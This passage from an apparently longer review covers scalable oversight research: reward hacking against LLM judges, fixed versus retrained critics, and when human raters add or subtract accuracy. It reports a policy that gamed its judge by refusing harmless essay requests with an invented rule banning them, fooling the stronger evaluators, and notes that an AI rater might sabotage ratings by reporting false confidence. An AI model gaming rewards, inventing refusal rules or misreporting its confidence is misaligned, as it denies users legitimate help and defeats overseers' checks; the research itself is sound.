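| 8B, reasoning, first imitated the gold evaluator's reasoning | 89.3 | High |

Every judge without reasoning led to reward hacking. Larger judges delayed it and allowed a higher peak, as in 2022, but neither size nor a penalty for moving away from the policy's original behaviour prevented it. A 1.7B reasoning judge that had imitated the gold evaluator's reasoning also failed, though less badly than its counterpart without reasoning. Agreement before training was again a poor guide, since the 14B judge with marking criteria had the highest agreement in the table and still failed.

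With the two successful judges, gold scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Liu and colleagues read the answers of the Llama policy trained with the 4B judge and found that the policy had learned to refuse requests. When a prompt asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful, the policy replied that platform rules did not allow it to write essays. It added a line marking the end of the response, a note praising the refusal as correct, and an invented rule that banned exactly this request. The gold evaluator accepted the invented rule and proposed a score of 9. The researchers found the same strategy throughout the more than 100 answers they inspected.

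The researchers rewrote the gold evaluator's instructions several times, but no version exposed the trick. The trick also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which compares pairs of answers on the public benchmark Arena-Hard. The 8B policy scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%. It had learned to deceive models much stronger than itself. Gao and colleagues thought their own models were too weak for this kind of manipulation. The two Qwen policies scored lower on the benchmark.

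A peak in the gold score therefore reveals exploitation only if the gold evaluator does not share the judge's weakness. Similarity between judge and gold evaluator may also explain why the two 2026 studies reached different conclusions about reasoning. In each study, the judges that produced the highest gold scores resembled the gold evaluator. Liu and colleagues' successful judges had copied its reasoning, while in the October study both the successful judges and the gold evaluator were answer-only models. The October researchers suggest that shared preferences could account for part of their result, but they did not test this. The studies also used different tasks and training methods, so the resemblance is only one possible explanation.

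Other results in the October study also suggest that its gold ratings don't reliably measure quality. With a 4B policy and a 4B answer-only judge, 94% of the stories had the same opening line when the gold rating peaked. A different model, Qwen3-235B, compared the best stories from policies trained with each kind of judge and showed no clear preference, choosing those from answer-only judges in 42 of 80 cases.

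Neither study used human raters. Human raters would hardly give full marks to a refusal to write a harmless essay, so they would probably have stopped that strategy early. But policies can mislead people in other ways, as they did in Wen and colleagues' RLHF experiment. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their design leaves out any difference between what raters choose and what people want.

### Why a critic needs retesting during training

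These experiments rewarded policies on a judge's verdicts alone, with no critic writing comments for a rater. But a similar problem arises with a critic, even if the policy never learns to deceive. Suppose a policy gets 40 of 100 answers wrong, and the critic can expose 30 of these errors but not the other 10. Training penalises the errors the critic exposes and rewards those it misses. Afterwards, the policy might make 5 errors that the critic can expose and 15 that it can't. The policy has improved from 60% to 80% correct, but the same critic now exposes 25% of its errors instead of 75%, and the rater accepts 15 wrong answers instead of 10.

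Verifiers catch a smaller share of a stronger model's errors even when that model was not trained against them, and training it on their verdicts can reduce that share further. A capability gap measured only before training can therefore overstate how much the critic will help later.

*No More Stale Feedback* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when a critic stays fixed while the policy learns. The policy attempted tasks such as online shopping and simulated science experiments, read the critic's comments and tried again. The researchers grouped the policy's failures by cause and found that the most common causes changed between early and late training. The table gives average scores across four sets of tasks.

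| Policy and critic | No critic | Fixed critic | Critic trained alongside the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 70.6 | 69.5 | 77.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.1 | 73.0 | 79.0 |

The paper reports that the 4B model lost 9.25 points when the critic was kept fixed, but the paper's own scores imply 8.3. On average, a fixed critic was slightly worse than none. However, the fixed critic apparently was never trained as a critic, so its poor results are not all due to becoming out of date. The shopping task is better evidence that a fixed critic becomes out of date, because the critic did well there early on and fell behind later.

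In *Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026), the evaluator writes a checklist for comparing several answers to the same prompt. As the policy improves, its answers become more alike in quality, and broad criteria such as clarity no longer separate them. The researchers trained a policy for one round, then continued with either the original evaluator or one retrained on the improved policy's answers. The retrained evaluator led to better results on all four benchmarks. More training alone does not seem to explain this, since further training on the old policy's answers helped the evaluator less and sometimes made it worse.

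Kim and colleagues likewise alternate between training the critic and training the policy. They argue that some critiques become redundant as the policy improves, while others that were once too difficult become usable.

Gao and colleagues' formula gives a rough estimate of what retraining the judge could gain. If $k$ successive judges, each trained on fresh labels, guide the policy over equal shares of the distance $d$, the gold score at $d$ is $\beta d \log k$ higher than with a single judge, and it peaks at $k$ times the distance. This assumes that each new judge is as hard to exploit as the first. The researchers did not test that assumption, and it seems optimistic for a policy that keeps improving.

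Elasky and colleagues recommend comparing the critic with an unaided judge before deployment. Developers should at least repeat that comparison during training, using new answers from the current policy each time. Testing only at the start and end is not enough, since the 8B policy in the October study passed its peak less than a third of the way through training. The labels for these tests should come from a source that was not used to train the judge or critic. Even then, someone should read some of the answers. Liu and colleagues discovered the refusals that way, while both the judge's scores and the gold scores were rising.

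## What the human rater adds as critics improve

Human raters can catch tricks that automated scores miss, such as the invented refusals, but they cost far more than a model and sometimes overrule a critic that is right. As critics improve, developers have to work out where people still make the ratings better.

For individual verdicts, they can calculate the rater's marginal value, which is the accuracy of rater and critic together minus the accuracy of the critic alone:

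$$M = \text{Acc}(\text{rater and critic}) - \text{Acc}(\text{critic alone}).$$

This mostly measures how well the rater checks the critic's claims. Raters also supply preferences that the critic cannot know, such as how blunt a user wants feedback to be. The formula doesn't apply to preferences, because what counts as accurate depends on people's own views. Raters can also provide labels that are independent of the models' errors, and calculating $M$ requires some of these labels.

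### When the rater makes a good critic worse

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 answers, 300 of them flawed. A critic flags answers as flawed, and a rater reviews every flag, confirming 95% of the correct flags and rejecting 60% of the false ones. The weaker critic in the table catches 80% of the flawed answers and falsely flags 20% of the sound ones. The stronger critic catches 95% and falsely flags 3%.

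| | Weaker critic | Stronger critic |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed answers flagged, out of 300 | 240 | 285 |
| Sound answers flagged, out of 700 | 140 | 21 |
| Errors by the critic alone | 200 | 36 |
| Flaws the critic misses | 60 | 15 |
| True flags the rater dismisses | 12 | 14.3 |
| False flags the rater upholds | 56 | 8.4 |
| Errors by rater and critic together | 128 | 37.7 |
| Marginal value of the rater | +7.2 points | −0.2 points |

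The rater cuts errors from 200 to 128 with the weaker critic, but raises them from 36 to about 38 with the stronger one. The rater helps only if they reject more false flags than true ones. They reject 60% of false flags and 5% of true ones, so with $T$ true flags and $F$ false ones, they help when $0.6F > 0.05T$, which means that fewer than 12 in 13 flags (92%) are right. The weaker critic's flags are right 63% of the time, well below that threshold, and the stronger critic's are right 93% of the time, just above it.

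This result assumes that the rater's skill stays constant while the critic improves. A better critic might give clearer evidence. If the rater then confirmed 98% of true flags, the total would fall to 29 errors, and the rater would be worth having. But a better critic's false flags might also be more convincing. If the rater rejected only 30% of them, the total would rise to 44.

The rater in this example also changes which errors remain. With the stronger critic, adding the rater cuts wrongly rejected answers from 21 to about 8 but raises wrongly accepted ones from 15 to about 29. If rewarding wrong answers does more harm in training, as Elasky and colleagues argue, the rater's overall effect is worse than the totals suggest. The rater also sees only flagged answers, so they can't catch flaws the critic missed. OpenAI's contractors contributed in much the same way when they edited CriticGPT's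 critiques, mainly by deleting bad comments.

### People with an unreliable assistant in 2022

The early evidence was encouraging. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported the first experiment based on "sandwiching", a design Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The ordinary people try to get reliable answers with the model's help, and the experts assess the results only at the end. This imitates supervising a model that no expert can match, except that the experts can check how well the supervisors did.

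Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic used an answer key instead of the experts. One group of participants answered exam questions on specialised subjects, and the other had five minutes to answer each question about a roughly 5,000-word story. Both groups could chat with a 52-billion-parameter assistant, which answered their questions but was not a critic.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
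| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, with the best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the assistant | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People added about 10 points to the assistant's own accuracy on both tasks, but each task had only four participants. The researchers had excluded a fifth person from each group for scoring too well without help (84% and 89%). That is reasonable in a sandwiching experiment, but it also removes people whom the assistant might not have helped. Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, which a rater would not, although their accuracy hardly improved as they went along. Even when the group answering exam questions was as certain as the scale allowed, its vote was right only 81% of the time.

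Whether the participants' gain will last depends partly on how they achieved it. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reanalysed the conversations and found that longer ones led to worse results on the exam questions. Participants sent an average of 4.5 messages before a right answer and 5.6 before a wrong one, and the difference was larger in a replication. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants answered the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the assistant's answer.

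By a rough calculation, this strategy could account for the whole gain. Someone who knew 43% of the answers and guessed the rest from four options would score 57%, as the participants did alone. Copying the assistant's direct answers to the remaining questions instead of guessing would raise the total to 76%, if the assistant was right on 57.2% of them (its score without special prompting). Copying requires no skill at catching the assistant's errors. The calculation generously assumes that the assistant is no less accurate on the questions the person can't answer than it is overall.

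The message counts do not prove that people used this strategy, because harder questions probably led to longer conversations. On the story questions, conversation length made no difference. Participants could ask for a quotation and check it by searching the text. Knowing things that the model does not know will help raters less as models learn more, but checking quotations will work for as long as the rater can read the source.

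### Teams that do worse than their better member

A larger body of research is less favourable. In 2024, Vaccaro and colleagues published a meta-analysis of 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. As Recchia and colleagues summarise it, people and AI together did significantly worse on average than the better of the two alone. Teams lost accuracy in decision-making tasks but gained in creating content. They usually did better than either the people or the AI alone when the people were better than the AI, but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

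Rating is a decision-making task, so this evidence suggests that once a critic improves enough to outperform its rater, adding the rater will make the ratings worse than the critic's alone. However, the experiments from 2022 and 2023 no longer showed an average loss across all tasks. Most of the 106 experiments also had little to do with supervising language models. An average over such varied tasks is a reason to measure the rater's contribution, but it cannot predict what a particular rater will add to a particular critic.

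### Giving people only the doubtful cases

If people add value only where they are better than the AI, a developer can try to give them only those cases. *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind paper, tested this by checking whether 1,918 sentences from Gemini's answers to users were factually accurate. The AI rater broke each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations and reached a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. Its final answer was the majority verdict, and its confidence was the share of attempts that agreed with that verdict.

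The AI was right 87.7% of the time, compared with 80.6% for a majority vote of human raters. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was 62% or lower, it was right 60.5% of the time and people were right 71.3%. Using human verdicts for those sentences and the AI's for the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3%. The researchers chose the 62% threshold because it worked well on these same sentences, so the gain would probably be slightly smaller on new ones.

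They then tested whether the AI's help made people more accurate on the doubtful sentences, which the AI judged less accurately than people did. Ten groups of about 72 raters each saw different parts of the AI's output. Showing only search results and quotations raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the AI's verdict would have been right, these raters' accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3%, and when it would have been wrong, they did no worse than unassisted raters. Raters who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right about 85% of the time when the AI was right, but became significantly less accurate when it was wrong, so they gained little overall. Raters who saw two AI arguments for opposite verdicts did no better than unassisted raters.

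In a further round with more ratings per sentence, people who saw the evidence were 84.5% accurate by majority vote on the 280 sentences. Combining their verdicts with the AI's gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, 3.6 points better than the AI alone. Some of the improvement from 89.3% may be due to practice, since people from the earlier rounds could take part again. People clearly did improve with practice, as unassisted individuals scored 82.7% on the full set in a later round, up from 75.1% at the start. In that round, the evidence no longer helped people on the doubtful sentences, and seeing the AI's full output made them less accurate. The assumption that people's skill is constant therefore fails, because they learn the task and also judge differently when they see the AI's verdict.

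### Research that makes people surer of a wrong answer

In the fact-checking experiment, the most useful help left out the AI's verdict. But raters in RLHF have to see the policy's answer, and they often assume that the policy is usually right. Recchia and colleagues tested how this affects them. They told participants that a model was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time" and gave them two-option questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an artificial language. The model answered 75% of these questions correctly when asked directly.

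In the first study, 192 people answered four questions each before and after talking to the model. Their accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, which was still below the model's. Half of them also read the model's arguments for both answers before the conversation. Reading them made no significant difference to overall accuracy, but those readers did better when the model was wrong. Kenton and colleagues found something similar with AI judges, which rejected more wrong answers once a critic had replied to the policy.

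The second study gave people much more time. For each of 48 questions, 106 freelancers read GPT-4's answer and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Half of them also had a list of points to investigate, written by GPT-4. They were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it. Both groups would have done slightly better by always agreeing with GPT-4. Experts judged only about 40% of the suggested points likely to help. Ten other people, who never saw an AI answer, also scored 73%, and the best two, with 90% and 88%, beat all 106 freelancers. Ten people are too few for a firm comparison, and the researchers did not assign them at random.

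After their research, participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to seek and favour information that supports one's existing beliefs. A participant who confirmed one true statement in a wrong answer may have trusted the rest more. This is plausible, but web searches may also have pointed to the wrong answer on the questions GPT-4 got wrong, which could have had the same effect. Comparing the two groups on just those questions would help separate the explanations, though ten unassisted people is a small sample.

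Later participants earned $15 for each correct answer, and they too became more confident in wrong answers. Careful, well-paid raters may therefore still add nothing. The AI judges that summarised a critic's claims instead of checking them had a similar weakness, but people who do real research can have it too.

### Assisted people against the AI alone in 2026

The largest recent comparison, *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026), covers 35,613 judgments from 416 people on 3,957 items. The tasks included spotting unsafe plans by AI agents, detecting deception by a model and checking facts. Three people judged each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's.

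The researchers tried two kinds of assistance. In one, Anthropic's Sonnet offered up to three possible answers in random order, each with a short reason. In the other, Google's Gemini divided the task into smaller questions, answered those it was confident about and left the rest to the person.

| | Help from Sonnet | Help from Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 65.3% | 63.4% |
| People alone | 62.5% | 62.5% |
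| People with help | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Model's errors that people got right, alone | 36.7% | 36.2% |
| Model's errors that people got right, with help | 20.6% | 21.8% |

With a model's help, people's overall scores hardly changed, but they corrected far fewer of the model's errors. Working alone, they were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all items. With Sonnet's help, this fell to about 7%. Their overall scores stayed about the same because they agreed with the model more often when it was right, which adds nothing to a system that already has the model's verdict. Unassisted groups also recognised 89.7% of unsafe plans, compared with 81.2% for groups helped by Sonnet and 84.9% for those helped by Gemini.

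The comparison somewhat disadvantages assistance because, on two factual datasets with almost two fifths of the items, the models could search the web when they answered alone but not when they assisted people. On one of these datasets, accuracy fell by 26.3 points with Sonnet's help. Shi and colleagues also describe the differences between conditions as observational, so assistance may not have caused all of them. Still, the loss on unsafe plans did not involve search, and it fits the over-reliance that Google DeepMind found.

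Unassisted people had more to contribute. If someone could always tell whether to trust the people or Sonnet, the combination would be right 78.0% of the time. Combining Sonnet with Gemini in the same way would give only 74.9%, because the two models' errors overlap more. Human judgment is therefore more useful as a second opinion than its accuracy suggests. The potential gain from adding it is probably smaller in general, though, because Shi and colleagues deliberately left out tasks on which models were already very accurate.

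Nobody found a reliable way to tell when to trust the human raters and when to trust the model. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and pairing of people with a model. Even when they chose the best rule for each combination in hindsight, the results were on average 0.3 points worse than using the better source alone. Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for a right answer than for a wrong one 73% of the time, and agreement among the human raters was an even weaker guide. Google DeepMind's simpler rule may have worked because its AI's confidence, based on 50 attempts at one task, was a better guide to where people had the advantage.

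### A weak judge can save at most half the labels

A developer also needs correct labels to find out how good the policy, judge or critic is. To need fewer of them, the developer can have a judge score thousands of answers, label a small random sample correctly, and use the sample to correct the judge's bias. For example, if the judge accepts 91% of all answers, and the sample shows that this is one percentage point too high, the corrected estimate is 90%. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, proved that this method at most halves the number of correct labels needed when the judge is no more accurate than the policy, however many answers the judge scores.

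The saving depends on the correlation $\rho$ between the judge's verdicts and the truth. With unlimited verdicts, the number of labels needed for a given precision falls to a share $1-\rho^2$ of what it would be without the judge. If the policy is right on a share $b$ of answers, and the judge accepts a share $p$ of the right answers and a share $a$ of all answers, then

$$\rho^2 = \frac{b}{1-b}\cdot\frac{(p-a)^2}{a(1-a)}.$$

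The next table applies this to a policy that gets 900 of 1,000 answers right. For the lenient judge, $\rho^2 = 9 \times (0.95-0.91)^2/(0.91 \times 0.09) = 0.18$.

| | Lenient judge | Strict judge | Stronger judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted, out of 900 | 855 | 800 | 891 |
| Wrong answers rejected, out of 100 | 45 | 100 | 90 |
| Judge's accuracy | 90% | 90% | 98.1% |
| Policy's accuracy, according to the judge | 91% | 80% | 90.1% |
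| $\rho^2$ | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.80 |
| Labels needed instead of 1,000 | 824 | 556 | 201 |

The lenient judge saves less than a fifth of the labels, even though it is 90% accurate and has a bias of only one point. The strict judge is close to the theoretical best for a judge that is no more accurate than the policy. It catches every wrong answer, but because it makes as many mistakes as the policy, half of its rejections are false.

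The proof assumes that answers are either right or wrong, that the judge is at least 50% accurate, that the developer picks the labelled answers at random, and that the corrected estimate is unbiased. If the judge makes only a fraction $\varepsilon$ as many mistakes as the policy, the limit rises from a factor of 2 to $2/\varepsilon$. Critics are supposed to provide this advantage on tasks where checking an answer is easier than producing one. In tests on exam questions and chatbot answers, Dorner and colleagues found that the saving with right-or-wrong verdicts exceeded one half only when the best models of the time judged a much weaker one. The result is about measuring a policy's accuracy, so it does not limit how much a policy can learn from a judge's verdicts.

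A developer could get around the limit by knowing in advance how the judge errs. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate. If both rates were known exactly, the policy's accuracy would follow from the share of answers accepted:

$$b = \frac{a - \text{FPR}}{\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}}.$$

For the lenient judge, this gives $(0.91-0.55)/(0.95-0.55)$, or 90%, without new labels. But the judge's acceptance rates change with the policy, as Zhou and colleagues showed with their grid. If a new policy is also right 90% of the time but the judge now accepts 83% of its wrong answers instead of 55%, the old rates would give an estimate of 97%, and the developer would need fresh labels to notice the error.

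Human labels help here only if they are correct. Dorner and colleagues point out that their limit also applies to crowdworkers who are less accurate than the policy. In the fact-checking experiment, ordinary individuals were initially right 75.1% of the time, so the researchers needed more careful raters to establish the correct labels. A second opinion is useful when its errors are independent, but a developer cannot treat it as the truth.

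### Auditing the critic or judging every answer

These results support moving people away from routine verdicts once a critic is better at them. People could instead decide what counts as a good answer, write the rules that AI raters apply, and audit samples of the ratings. The Google DeepMind researchers expect human input to remain necessary even if AI produces all the ratings used in training, because people would still train and evaluate the AI raters.

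They also give reasons to keep people involved more directly. An AI rater that is better overall may still do unexpectedly badly on some problems, and it may be harder for a policy to exploit the weaknesses of people and AI at once. A capable AI rater might also sabotage the ratings. Sending only low-confidence cases to people would not guard against this, since a dishonest rater could report high confidence. People therefore also need to judge some cases chosen without regard to the AI's confidence.

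Judging preferences is harder to delegate to a critic than checking facts. A critic can point out that a wedding speech gets the groom's name wrong, but it can't know whether the couple would enjoy a joke about his first marriage. In a post about their research, Bridgers, Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition the source of information about human values, even if that information can be difficult to get. A commenter replied that people are inconsistent, and that a capable enough AI could predict what a committee of people would decide. If the prediction were accurate, the committee would not have to meet. The commenter added that real committees are easier to manipulate than predicted ones.

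Bridgers and colleagues answered that someone would still have to check whether the predictions were accurate, and keep checking as values change. That is a good reply, but it supports having people audit the predictions more than having them rate every answer. They accept that less human input might be needed if the predictions proved reliable. The remaining disagreement is about how often to check and whether human inconsistency is noise to remove or part of what the AI should learn.

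Auditing the critic is also difficult. The stronger critic in the first example leaves 694 answers unflagged, of which 15 are flawed. A random sample of 100 of these would contain no flawed answers about 9% of the time. If the auditor catches 60% of flaws and wrongly objects to 5% of sound answers, they would report about six flawed answers in the sample on average, of which only about one would actually be flawed. The developer would then think the critic was missing almost three times as many flaws as it is. Auditing a good critic takes fewer people than rating every answer, but the auditors need more time or expertise than the raters they replace.
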